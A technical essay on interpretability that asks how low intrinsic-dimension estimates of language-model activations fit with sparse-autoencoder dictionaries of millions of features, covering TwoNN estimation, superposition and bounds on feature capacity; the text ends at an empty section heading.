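# How low intrinsic dimension and many superposed features can both hold in language-model activations

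## Two findings about activations that seem to conflict

A large language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Some interpretability researchers treat these lists as points in a space, and they usually find that the points vary in about ten independent ways. Others use tools to catalogue the separate properties of the text that the lists encode, and these catalogues have tens of thousands of entries, sometimes more than a million. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released hundreds of these catalogues publicly in *Gemma Scope*, hoping they would help with tasks such as detecting hallucinations, debugging unexpected behaviour and preventing deception by autonomous systems. The two findings seem to conflict because it is unclear how lists that vary in only about ten ways could encode so many properties.

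### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation, though many papers use the term "hidden state". A sentence of 20 tokens in a model with 26 layers produces 520 activations, counting only one per token at each layer.

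Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. Both blocks compute an update and add it to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues describe the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to later ones. They suggest that this is why a small error in rebuilding it can hurt the model's predictions more than a large error in the output of a single block. Both kinds of researcher take many of their measurements from the residual stream.

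The length of the vector is the ambient dimension, written $d$. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) lists values of 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608 for the three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. An activation in the smallest of these, 2B, is therefore a point in a space with 2,304 axes. In Pythia, a family of open models that researchers often use for this sort of work, the 70-million-parameter version has a residual stream of only 512 numbers. Engineers choose $d$ before training, so it sets the size of the space available to the activations but doesn't measure how much of that space they occupy.

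### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe small movements within it. For example, if a bead is threaded on a wire that winds through a room, locating it takes three coordinates for someone who doesn't know the wire's path. Someone who does know the path needs only the bead's distance from one end of the wire. The bead's possible positions therefore have an intrinsic dimension of one, even though they lie in three-dimensional space.

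Intrinsic dimension is measured within a small region around each point, so the wire can loop past every corner of the room and still have an intrinsic dimension of one. At any given spot, the bead can only slide forwards or backwards. Linear dimension does reflect the looping. It is the number of principal components (perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the points spread along each) needed to account for a stated share of the variance, usually 99%. A wire that bends in all directions has a linear dimension of three, since no flat sheet contains it.

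One reason to expect low intrinsic dimension in language-model activations is that a few choices can produce a very large number of sentences. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) built sentences from a fixed template with 12 slots and a list of 50 words for each slot. The template allows about $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ sentences ($50^{12}$), but writing one takes only 12 choices. If a model has captured the template, the geometry of its activations might reflect something like those few choices rather than the number of possible sentences.

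The researchers fed 17-word sentences to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and seven Pythia models, in samples of 10,000 sentences. They kept only the last token's activation from each sentence, because in these models only the last token has access to the whole sentence. They then estimated the intrinsic dimension at every layer from the distances between neighbouring points. It was on the order of 10, while the ambient and linear dimensions were both on the order of 1,000. The pattern was the same for excerpts of equal length from the Pile, a large collection of books, code and web text. In wider models, the linear dimension grew in proportion to the width, but the intrinsic dimension hardly changed.

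Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, found similar dimensions using all the tokens of one text, where Lee and colleagues had used the last tokens of many sentences. They also relied mainly on a different estimator. Across models from the Gemma, Qwen and RoBERTa families, well-formed texts had dimensions between about 5 and 15, with scientific prose near 8 and fiction and opinion writing near 10.5. The range is narrow partly because they had already removed texts under 150 tokens and texts whose estimate was unstable or outside the range 2 to 18. But if typical values were in the hundreds, this filter would have removed nearly all the texts, and about two thirds remained.

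### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. Researchers know this definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the term hard to define and offered three working definitions instead of committing to one.

They were more definite about how a network represents a feature. On their account, each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation is $x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2$. The network may need a complicated computation to work out from the text that $x_1$ should be large, but the last step, from strengths to activation, is simple addition.

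A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions. In superposition, a model represents more than $d$ features as directions in this space, so some of those directions must overlap.

The smallest case worth drawing has three features in a plane. Place three arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other, so that the inner product of any two is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. To read a feature back, take the inner product of the activation with that feature's arrow and replace any negative result with zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, work through what happens:

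- If only feature 1 is present, with strength $t$, the three readings are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. The two negative readings become zero and the recovery is exact.
- If all three are present with equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero. No method of any kind can tell this apart from an input with no features at all.

When features 1 and 2 are both present with strength $t$, the readings are $t/2$, $t/2$ and $-t$, so the method finds the right pair but at half their true strength. Superposition therefore suits features rare enough that they seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were common, the network represented only the two most important. When each was present only about 5% of the time, it arranged all five in a pentagon.

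How many features a space can hold depends on how much overlap is tolerated and how the features are read back, so Shi and colleagues add to the definition the condition that a single decoder must recover every feature to a stated accuracy. This is easy to check in the toy networks because the experimenters chose the features. Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes superposition in real models as still a hypothesis.

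### Sparse autoencoders

Without a list of features, researchers try to learn one from the activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a separate network that they train to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For an activation $x$, the SAE computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, v_i .$$

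The first equation produces $M$ nonnegative strengths $f_1(x), \dots, f_M(x)$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to exactly zero. In the version that Lieberum and colleagues use, a strength is kept only if it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each entry. The second equation multiplies each direction $v_i$ by its strength and adds the results to a constant vector to get $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction of $x$.

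The list of directions $v_1, \dots, v_M$ is the dictionary, and one entry in it is a latent. Many papers call the entries features. Lieberum and colleagues deliberately do not, because whether an entry the SAE has learned corresponds to a property the model itself represents is an open question in each case. The number of latents with a non-zero strength on a given token is that token's L0, and the particular set of them is its support. During training the SAE minimises

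$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{L0}(x),$$

so every additional active latent has to pay for itself with a better reconstruction. A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter descriptions and worse copies.

Early dictionaries were small. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked with Pythia models whose activations have 512 or 1,024 coordinates, and in their main comparison of interpretability the dictionary had only twice as many latents as the activation had coordinates. A year later, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents on Gemma 2. One of the largest, for layer 12 of the 2B model, is listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such dictionaries. It has 1,048,576 latents, about 455 for each coordinate of the activation, and on average 107 of them are active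 at once, or roughly one in 9,800. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries in the same range of sizes on the newer Gemma 3 models and aimed for an L0 (the average number of latents active at once) of between 10 and 150. This is some evidence that large dictionaries remain trainable from one generation of models to the next, though much the same team used much the same design both times.

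### The argument for a contradiction

Both descriptions can apply to one model. Pedashenko and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of texts under Gemma 2 2B and used one of the 16,384-latent dictionaries for the same model to study what raises or lowers it. Latents for formal academic style were associated with lower intrinsic dimension, and latents for personal or emotional writing with higher. They saw no conflict between the dictionary and the dimension estimates.

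But it is easy to construct one:

1. The activations of a language model have an intrinsic dimension of about ten.
2. These activations carry many thousands of features.
3. A set of intrinsic dimension $m$ can carry at most $m$ features.

The first and third premises imply that the activations carry about ten features at most, but according to the second, they carry thousands. At least one of the three premises must therefore be false.

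The first premise rests on measurements by Lee and colleagues and by Pedashenko and colleagues, and depends on their choice of points and estimator. The second goes beyond what anyone has measured directly, because an SAE gives a number of latents, and inferring the number of features from it requires assuming that a good share of the latents match something in the model. Lieberum and colleagues note that many of the more than 30 million latents across all the dictionaries in their main release probably overlap.

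Much of premise 3's appeal comes from the words used to describe intrinsic dimension. Lee and colleagues explain it as the number of "degrees of freedom, or latent features, needed to describe the underlying manifold" (a manifold is a smooth set, such as the wire). If intrinsic dimension counts latent features, then ten dimensions would seem to mean ten features, and premise 3 looks true almost by definition. Superposition does not directly refute it. Elhage and colleagues reject the idea that a linear representation can store only as many features as it has dimensions, but they mean the dimensions of the whole space, $d$. The limit in premise 3 is $m$, which is smaller by a factor of a hundred or more.

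There are three possible explanations. First, the findings may really conflict because one of them is wrong. Either the estimators miss most of the ways in which activations vary, or the SAEs split a simple object into pieces that the model doesn't use. Second, the two numbers may measure different objects. An estimate of intrinsic dimension concerns small movements among one chosen set of points, such as the last tokens of 10,000 short sentences, whereas a dictionary has to represent billions of tokens of varied text. A limit on those movements might therefore not limit the size of the dictionary. Third, both findings may hold and together restrict which interpretability methods can work, because a method would have to handle a huge number of features in activations that vary locally in very few ways. The third explanation is compatible with the second but not with the first.

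## What an estimate of intrinsic dimension measures

The first premise of that argument is that activations have an intrinsic dimension of about ten. Intrinsic dimension is a property of a smooth set of points, but researchers have only a finite sample from that set, so they estimate the dimension from the distances between the sampled points. Most studies of language models use an estimator called TwoNN, for "two nearest neighbours", which Facco and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018).

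### From two distances to a dimension

For a given activation, TwoNN uses only the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest other activations in the sample.

To see what this ratio has to do with dimension, draw a ball of radius $r_2$ around the chosen point. Exactly one other point lies inside it. If the sample is spread evenly through this small region, that point is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The chance that it lies within a shorter distance $s$ is then the volume of the small ball divided by the volume of the large one. In $m$ dimensions volume grows as the $m$-th power of the radius, so the chance is $(s/r_2)^m$. The ratio $\mu$ exceeds a value $t$ when $r_1$ is less than $r_2/t$, which has probability $t^{-m}$. The cumulative distribution of the ratio is therefore

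$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-m}, \qquad \mu \ge 1.$$

Half of the ratios exceed 2 on a line, 1.07 in ten dimensions, and 1.0007 in a thousand. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so a point's two nearest neighbours are at nearly the same distance from it.

The formula does not contain the density of the points, so crowded and sparse regions give the same distribution of ratios, provided the density is roughly constant out to the second neighbour. Facco and colleagues stopped at two neighbours because a larger neighbourhood is more likely to include a change in density.

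It follows from the formula that $\ln \mu$ has an average of $1/m$, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of the dimension from $n$ points is

$$\hat m = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \mu_i}.$$

Suppose five activations have the ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08. Their logarithms are 0.0488, 0.0953, 0.0198, 0.1823 and 0.0770, which add up to 0.4232. The estimate is $5/0.4232$, or about 11.8.

With only five ratios, other ways of fitting the same formula give different estimates. Setting $F$ to one half gives $\hat m = \ln 2/\ln \mu$, where $\mu$ is the median ratio. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) also uses this form. The median of the five ratios is 1.08, so the estimate is 9.0. A third version plots $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln \mu$ and takes the slope. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits the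 line through the origin and discards the largest 10% of the ratios, because a few extreme ones can tilt it. Without the largest of the five ratios, the slope is 14.2. If the formula holds, the three versions converge as the sample grows, and with 10,000 points the random error is about 1% of the estimate. A large gap between them in a sample of that size would mean that the ratios don't follow the formula.

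Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, used TwoNN alongside two of its relatives. One is an older maximum-likelihood estimator by Levina and Bickel, which looks at $k$ neighbours and produces a separate estimate for every point:

$$\hat m_k(x) = \left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_k(x)}{r_j(x)}\right)^{-1}.$$

Averaging these local estimates with a harmonic mean gives exactly the TwoNN formula above when $k=2$. With an ordinary mean, the same five ratios give 20.0 instead of 11.8. The other related estimator is Gride, which Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) derived in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* by replacing the first and second neighbours with more distant ones. Gride is more robust to noise, and researchers can see how the estimate changes with distance by using increasingly distant neighbours.

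Lee and colleagues found that TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator gave nearly identical results on language models. This agreement is only weak support for either estimator, because both assume that the density of points is locally even and would both be wrong if that assumption failed.

### The contrast with linear dimension

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the linear dimension. It weights every point in the sample equally, however far apart the points are, and doesn't use neighbours.

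The two quantities can differ by any amount. Consider the closed curve with the 1,000 coordinates

$$(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \dots, \cos 500t, \sin 500t).$$

A single number $t$ locates any point on the curve, so the curve's intrinsic dimension is one. But its variance is the same along all 1,000 axes, and PCA needs 990 components to capture 99% of the variance. With a sample of 10,000 points, neighbours in the sample are also neighbours along the curve, and TwoNN gives an estimate of about one. With 100 points, most neighbours are far apart along the curve, nearly all the distances between points are about equal, and the estimate is well above one.

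Papers don't always use different names for different measures of dimension. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) uses "intrinsic" for a count of principal components. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) warns that manifold dimension, covariance rank and effective rank measure different properties and need not agree. It also raises the question of whether a measurement stays the same under a change of coordinates. One can stretch some of a model's internal coordinates and adjust its weights so that the outputs stay the same. Stretching a smooth set preserves its true dimension but changes the distances between points, so it can change which points are neighbours and what TwoNN returns.

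### Both measurements on the same models

Lee and colleagues found a low intrinsic dimension using TwoNN and a high linear dimension using PCA with a 99% variance threshold on the same activations. Their seven Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and they repeated each measurement on five samples. They averaged the results over each model's layers and fitted a straight line to these averages against model width. The slopes in the table give the number of extra dimensions per extra coordinate of width.

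| Text | Linear slope | Linear $R$ | TwoNN slope | TwoNN $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 12 independent word choices | 0.46 | 0.996 | 0.0023 | 0.13 |
| The same sentences with words shuffled | 0.62 | 0.992 | 0.0011 | 0.016 |
| The Pile | 0.81 | 0.999 | 0.0017 | 0.0009 |

On the Pile, a model with 1,000 more coordinates has about 810 more linear dimensions and fewer than two more intrinsic ones. The increase in intrinsic dimension is small but statistically significant, so width appears to make some difference. If intrinsic dimension had grown as fast as width, the increase would have been several hundred times larger.

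They also reduced the number of independent choices without changing how often each word appeared. Grouping adjacent words into fixed pairs cut the choices from 12 to six, fixed groups of three cut them to four, and fixed groups of four cut them to three. Both measurements fell with every reduction, at every layer. In trained models, the intrinsic dimension was about 25 higher for the 12-choice text than for the 3-choice text.

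If the gap is about 25, the estimate for the 12-choice text must be above 25, more than twice the number of choices. TwoNN ranks the datasets correctly, but its estimates don't equal the number of choices. There is no strong reason to expect them to, because each slot has 50 possible words, and 50 job titles probably differ from one another in more than one way. "Order 10", read as "about ten" for all activations, is therefore a bit low, and "ten to a few tens" fits these results better.

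Shuffling the words of each sentence lowered intrinsic dimension and raised linear dimension. Across the datasets, linear dimension closely followed how well a file of the sentences compresses, with rank correlations of at least 0.86 in seven of the nine models. The correlations for intrinsic dimension ranged from −0.36 to 0.05. Lee and colleagues infer that intrinsic dimension reflects meaning and linear dimension reflects surface form. The gap in intrinsic dimension between ordinary and shuffled text appeared at around training step 1,000, when the models began to improve at language tasks, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it. However, Lee and colleagues also suggest that a model may be unable to integrate shuffled text, which is very unlike anything in the training data.

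A few coordinates with very large values can also distort estimates of linear dimension. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, such coordinates account for nearly all the variance, so fewer than 50 components reached the 99% threshold for shuffled text in the middle layers. Raising the threshold to 99.9% reduced the effect.

### How the estimate changes from layer to layer

An average over layers hides how intrinsic dimension changes from one layer to the next. Ansuini and colleagues (2019) found that intrinsic dimension in image classifiers rises through the early layers and then falls, a shape they called a hunchback. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) found early peaks in transformers too. In protein sequence models, the estimate reached 20 to 32, depending on model size, and then settled between 5 and 7.

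Wang and colleagues trained two mixture-of-experts language models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward networks. They used TwoNN to estimate intrinsic dimension at every layer from 5,000 tokens. The models' residual streams have 1,024 and 1,280 coordinates.

| Depth in the model | 3.4B parameters | 8B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | 2.1 | 2.1 |
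| One quarter | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| One half | 13.4 | 14.0 |
| Three quarters | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| After the last layer | 10.0 | 10.4 |

The highest values are 14.1 and 15.0, slightly past the middle. A separate training run of the 8B model already showed much the same profile after 2,000 steps.

Measurements on last tokens broadly agree. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports TwoNN estimates from five samples of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each 100 words long. The estimates peaked in the middle layers of every model tested, and peaked again near the end in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimates that the intrinsic dimension of activations in six smaller GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models is 1–3% of the ambient dimension.

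The hump is less regular in the residual stream. Joshi and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open models with widths from 768 to 4,096 and mostly estimated intrinsic dimensions between 5 and 37. The estimates clearly rose and fell in the output of the feed-forward blocks, but in the residual stream they changed more smoothly and sometimes in only one direction. Joshi and colleagues describe their estimates as noisy.

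Linear dimension also tends to be higher in the middle layers. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* covers 58 models, and in 76% of them the middle third of the layers used a larger share of the available width than the layers at either end. Training produces this pattern, since an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-3B used about 91% of its width on average, with no rise in the middle layers.

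A single estimate of a model's intrinsic dimension depends on the layer as well as the estimator. In the models that Wang and colleagues trained, the choice of layer alone changes the estimate by a factor of seven. Researchers can therefore compare layers within one model to test whether sparse autoencoders do worse where intrinsic dimension is higher.

### The choice of inputs

An estimate describes the activations that a particular set of texts produces, so changing the texts can change the estimate even if the model stays the same. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2024) varied the number of worked examples in a prompt from 0 to 20 and applied TwoNN to the last-token activations of 5,000 prompts. In Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B, the estimates fluctuated until there were about five to ten examples, then levelled off or declined. Prompting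 with examples also gave higher estimates than fine-tuning on the same task. Janapati and Ji note that Doimo and colleagues had found the opposite for fine-tuning, which suggests that the result depends on details of the set-up.

Both kinds of dimension also rose when Lee and colleagues lengthened their template from 5 words to 17, though most of the increase came before the template reached 11 words.

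The samples differ even more between studies. Wang and colleagues drew tokens from every position in many texts of up to 2,048 tokens, while Lee and colleagues used last tokens and Pedashenko and colleagues used single texts. The three clouds of points have different shapes, and their estimates might have differed much more than they do. It is reassuring that all the estimates are low, but their similarity doesn't show that the three clouds share one underlying ten-dimensional object.

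### Discrete words

The TwoNN formula assumes that the points come from a continuous set, but text is made of separate words. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the estimate as the dimension one would infer from these points if they had come from a smooth manifold.

The mismatch is most obvious before the first layer, where every occurrence of a word has the same vector. Wang and colleagues obtained estimates of 0.19 and 0.18 there, which are meaningless as dimensions. If a word occurs twice in the sample, the distance to its nearest neighbour is zero or close to it, so the ratio is very large and the estimate falls towards zero. They exclude this layer for that reason. The same effect may partly explain the value of about two after the first layer, since a single layer does little to separate two occurrences of a word.

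Artificial text can have a different form of the problem, because it can contain duplicate sentences. When Lee and colleagues fixed words in groups of four, only $50^3$, or 125,000, sentences were possible, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 400 identical pairs. Researchers can delete exact duplicates, but near-duplicates remain. The procedure in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026), a study of image networks, begins with this deletion.

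The unrestricted grammar has the opposite problem. It allows so many sentences that a sample of 10,000 contains hardly any close pairs. The best match for a given sentence usually shares only three or four of its 12 variable words. The activations may be closer than this suggests, because a model can place "doctor" near "nurse". Still, moving from a sentence to its nearest neighbour typically changes eight or nine words, which most people wouldn't call a small movement.

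### Distance and sample size

The bead on a wire has an intrinsic dimension of one only if the wire is infinitely thin. For a real wire, measurements at distances shorter than its thickness give three dimensions, and measurements at somewhat longer distances give one. At distances comparable to the room, where separate loops of the wire come close to each other, the estimate can rise again. The density of the sample determines which of these distances an estimate reflects, because a point's nearest neighbours are closer in a denser sample. Facco and colleagues examine how the estimate changes with scale to separate the meaningful dimensions from those due to noise. Gride does the same using more distant neighbours.

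In high dimensions, making a sample denser is extremely expensive. Eckmann and Ruelle worked out how expensive for a different estimator, the correlation dimension, which comes from the share of all pairs of points that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$. In a set of dimension $D$ this share grows as $\varepsilon^D$. Let $E$ be the largest distance in the sample and take $\varepsilon = \rho E$, where $\rho$ is a small fraction. The share of pairs within $\varepsilon$ is about $\rho^D$, and $N$ points make on the order of $N^2$ pairs, so for there to be any such pairs $N^2\rho^D$ must be at least about one. Solving for $D$ gives the limit that *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021) quotes:

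$$D_{\max} = \frac{2\log N}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

For 10,000 points and $\rho = 0.1$, the limit is 8, and a million points raise it only to 12. The choice of $\rho$ is a matter of judgement. Setting $\rho = 0.5$ raises the limit for 10,000 points to about 27, but that means treating two points as close when they are half as far apart as the most distant pair. *Estimating fractal dimensions* also gives a rule that a reliable estimate of dimension $x$ needs about $10^{2+0.4x}$ points, which is a million points for ten dimensions.

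Many published estimates for language models are above these limits. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 5,000 tokens used by Wang and colleagues would support a correlation dimension of at most 7.4, but their TwoNN estimate peaks at 15. The limit doesn't invalidate that estimate, because TwoNN doesn't fit a slope over a range of distances and so needs no pairs at a tenth of the sample's diameter. It would work at any spacing in a flat, evenly filled space without edges.

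The limit does indicate how far apart the neighbours are. In an $m$-dimensional set, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is very roughly $N^{-1/m}$ of the size of the whole set. With 10,000 points, that is 1% in two dimensions, 40% in ten and 69% in 25. An estimate of 25 from 10,000 points therefore gives little information about small neighbourhoods. It depends on the density staying even and the set staying flat across most of its extent.

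When these conditions fail, TwoNN usually underestimates the dimension. Facco and colleagues showed that it converges to the correct dimension as the sample grows, and they tested it on curved and uneven data, but only up to dimension 20. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) cites Denti and colleagues on TwoNN's negative bias in high dimensions and on complicated manifolds.

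We can calculate the bias for 10,000 points drawn from a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of one along each of 1,000 axes. A typical point is 31.6 from the centre and 44.7 from another typical point. Its nearest neighbour is about 41.5 away, which is farther than the centre. The density is far from constant over that distance, and the TwoNN estimate is a little under 200. The estimate is about 50 for a 100-dimensional cloud and between 9 and 10 for a ten-dimensional one.

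This bias is severe, but it would not explain the low published estimates if activations filled their linear dimensions evenly. TwoNN would then return a value in the hundreds, whereas most published values are below 40.

Activations could also form a cloud that is much longer in some directions than in others. For example, a cloud with no curvature could have ten long axes that carry 95% of the variance and 1,000 short axes that share the remaining 5%. Its true dimension is 1,010, and PCA needs about 810 components to reach 99% of the variance. With 10,000 points, the long axes mostly determine which points are neighbours, so TwoNN gives roughly 14. Lee and colleagues reported the same pattern of an intrinsic dimension near ten and a linear dimension near 1,000, which arises in this example without any low-dimensional manifold.

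Some evidence suggests that real activations share part of this structure. Lee and colleagues also computed the participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. This is another linear measure, and it is small when a few directions hold most of the variance. For ordinary text it was lower than the TwoNN estimate. They discounted this value because a linear dimension can't be lower than the true intrinsic dimension, and noted that the components it counted explained only 60–80% of the variance. But the result also means most of the variance lies in a few tens of directions, with the rest spread over hundreds more. It doesn't show whether the activations are curved, flat or a mixture of the two.

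Small samples distort linear measures as well. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) measures Llama 3 activations, which have 4,096 coordinates, using 483 sentences per language. PCA can't find more than 482 dimensions in 483 points, and differences between layers became visible only after a correction for sample size.

Corrections to intrinsic estimates can be just as large. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* compares two calibrations of Gride on four image classifiers. At the layer where the estimates peak, one calibration gives values between 17 and 37, and the other between 115 and 248. The gap may be smaller in language models, but the lower range is close to what researchers usually report for them.

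Schulte (2026) goes further in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, arguing from theory and experiments that the common estimators don't track the true intrinsic dimension of neural representations. If so, the differences in estimates between layers and between kinds of text may be real, but the estimates aren't counts of dimensions. The measurements still support a weaker version of premise 1, that at the spacing of a few thousand sampled tokens, neighbouring activations are arranged much as they would be in a space of ten to a few tens of dimensions. They don't show how many further, smaller variations exist below that spacing.

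## What a count of features measures

The second premise of the argument is that activations carry many thousands of features. The numbers behind this premise come from several kinds of count and differ enormously. An activation at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates, and the largest Gemma Scope dictionary for that layer has 1,048,576 latents. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) found that 249,566 of these latents fired on more than one token in 10,000, and that only 1,427 influenced the model's output by more than a set threshold. A fourth number, from geometry, is how many directions would fit in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Treating any of these four numbers as a count of features requires further assumptions.

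### Directions that fit in the space

A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for 2,304 mutually orthogonal directions, and for far more if small overlaps are acceptable. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show this with a standard random construction. Flip a coin for each coordinate of each direction, and set the coordinate to $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$. Every direction then has length one. The inner product of two directions is the average of $d$ random values of $+1$ or $-1$, so it is usually close to zero, and the chance that its size exceeds $c$ is at most $2e^{-dc^2/2}$. Among $M$ directions there are about $M^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than $c$ is at most $M^2e^{-dc^2/2}$. As long as this is below one, some sequence of coin flips works. The space therefore has room for about

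$$M = e^{dc^2/4}$$

directions, and possibly more.

The number of directions the formula guarantees depends heavily on the allowed overlap $c$. For $d = 2{,}304$, it guarantees only 317 directions at $c = 0.1$, which is fewer than the 2,304 orthogonal directions in the space. It guarantees 2.5 million at $c = 0.16$ and ten billion at $c = 0.2$. An overlap of 0.16 corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, so all the latents in the largest dictionary could point in directions more than 80 degrees apart.

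But an activation is a sum of several directions, and one also has to be able to read the separate strengths back from the sum. Suppose at most $k$ features are active at once, with strengths between $-1$ and $1$. The inner product of the activation with one feature's direction equals that feature's strength plus interference from the other active features. Each contributes at most $c$, so the total error is at most $kc$. To keep it below $\varepsilon$, set $c = \varepsilon/k$, which requires a width of about

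$$d = \frac{4k^2\ln M}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number of features enters only through its logarithm, but the number active at once enters as a square.

Garg and colleagues' main result is that no other linear readout can do much better. For a fixed error, the width must be at least a constant times

$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{M}{k}.$$

The proof arranges the overlaps between every readout vector and every feature direction in an $M \times M$ matrix of rank at most $d$. A theorem by Alon limits how closely a low-rank matrix can resemble the identity, so if $d is too small, any group of $M/(4k+1)$ features must contain a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$. Turán's theorem on graphs then implies that some readout vector interferes this strongly with at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those interferences have the same sign, so an input with only $k$ of these same-sign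 features active produces an error above $\varepsilon$.

Non-linear readouts need far fewer dimensions. In compressed sensing, a decoder finds the combination of strengths that reproduces the activation with the smallest total absolute strength. With suitable feature directions, this recovers every strength exactly if $d$ is at least a constant times $k\ln(M/k)$. The required $d$ therefore grows roughly linearly with $k$, rather than with $k^2$ as it does for a linear readout.

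Shi and colleagues give a small example of the difference. Two features share one coordinate, and the activation is the first feature's value minus the second's. A decoder that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are present. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, this decoder explains about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder explains 50%, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score badly on a feature even when the activation encodes it.

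The next table applies the formulas to 1,048,576 features with an error of one half, which is just small enough to tell a strength of zero from a strength of one. The last row uses 107 active features, the average number of active latents in the million-latent dictionary. The number of active features in the model itself is unknown.

| Features active at once | Width that suffices for a linear readout | $k\ln(M/k)$, before an unknown constant |
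|---|---|---|
| 1 | 222 | 14 |
| 3 | 1,996 | 38 |
| 10 | 22,200 | 116 |
| 107 | 2.5 million | 983 |

With 2,304 coordinates, the linear construction guarantees only three active features at a time. For 107 active features, it needs more dimensions than there are features, which makes it useless because each feature could then have its own axis.

The right-hand column needs more caution because the theory establishes how the required width grows, but nobody has determined the constant for a real model. If the constant were one, 107 active features would fit easily in 2,304 dimensions, but they would not fit if it were three. The lower bound for linear readouts also has an unknown constant, and it applies only when $\varepsilon > \sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt M$, which in this example fails once $k$ exceeds 37. So the bound can't be used to rule a million features with 107 active in or out.

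The guarantees also cover the worst possible combination of features, whereas in a typical combination some of the interference cancels. With random directions and 107 active features of strength one, the interference on an inactive feature has a standard deviation of about 0.22. A threshold of one half would still flag about 1% of the inactive features, which is over 10,000 false alarms if there are a million features and only 107 are active.

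This matters for SAEs because their encoder applies a threshold to a linear readout of the activation. Garg and colleagues prove that, for features that are either present or absent, adding a bias and an increasing activation function to the readout doesn't change the near-quadratic growth. The result also applies to a single neuron in the model's next layer. An activation could therefore contain features that a slower, non-linear procedure would recover but that neither an SAE encoder nor the next layer could read in one step.

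Features don't need nearly orthogonal directions. Garg and colleagues separate a feature's representation vector, which the model adds to the activation, from its probe vector, which reads the feature's strength back from the activation. Each probe has to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors can all point in almost the same direction, provided the vectors are long enough. If all the vectors have length close to one, each feature again has its own direction, with little overlap. Counting nearly orthogonal directions can therefore show that a space has enough room for the features, but not how many it contains. The formulas limit the number of features in terms of $d$ and $k$, and intrinsic dimension appears in none of them.

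### The size of the dictionary

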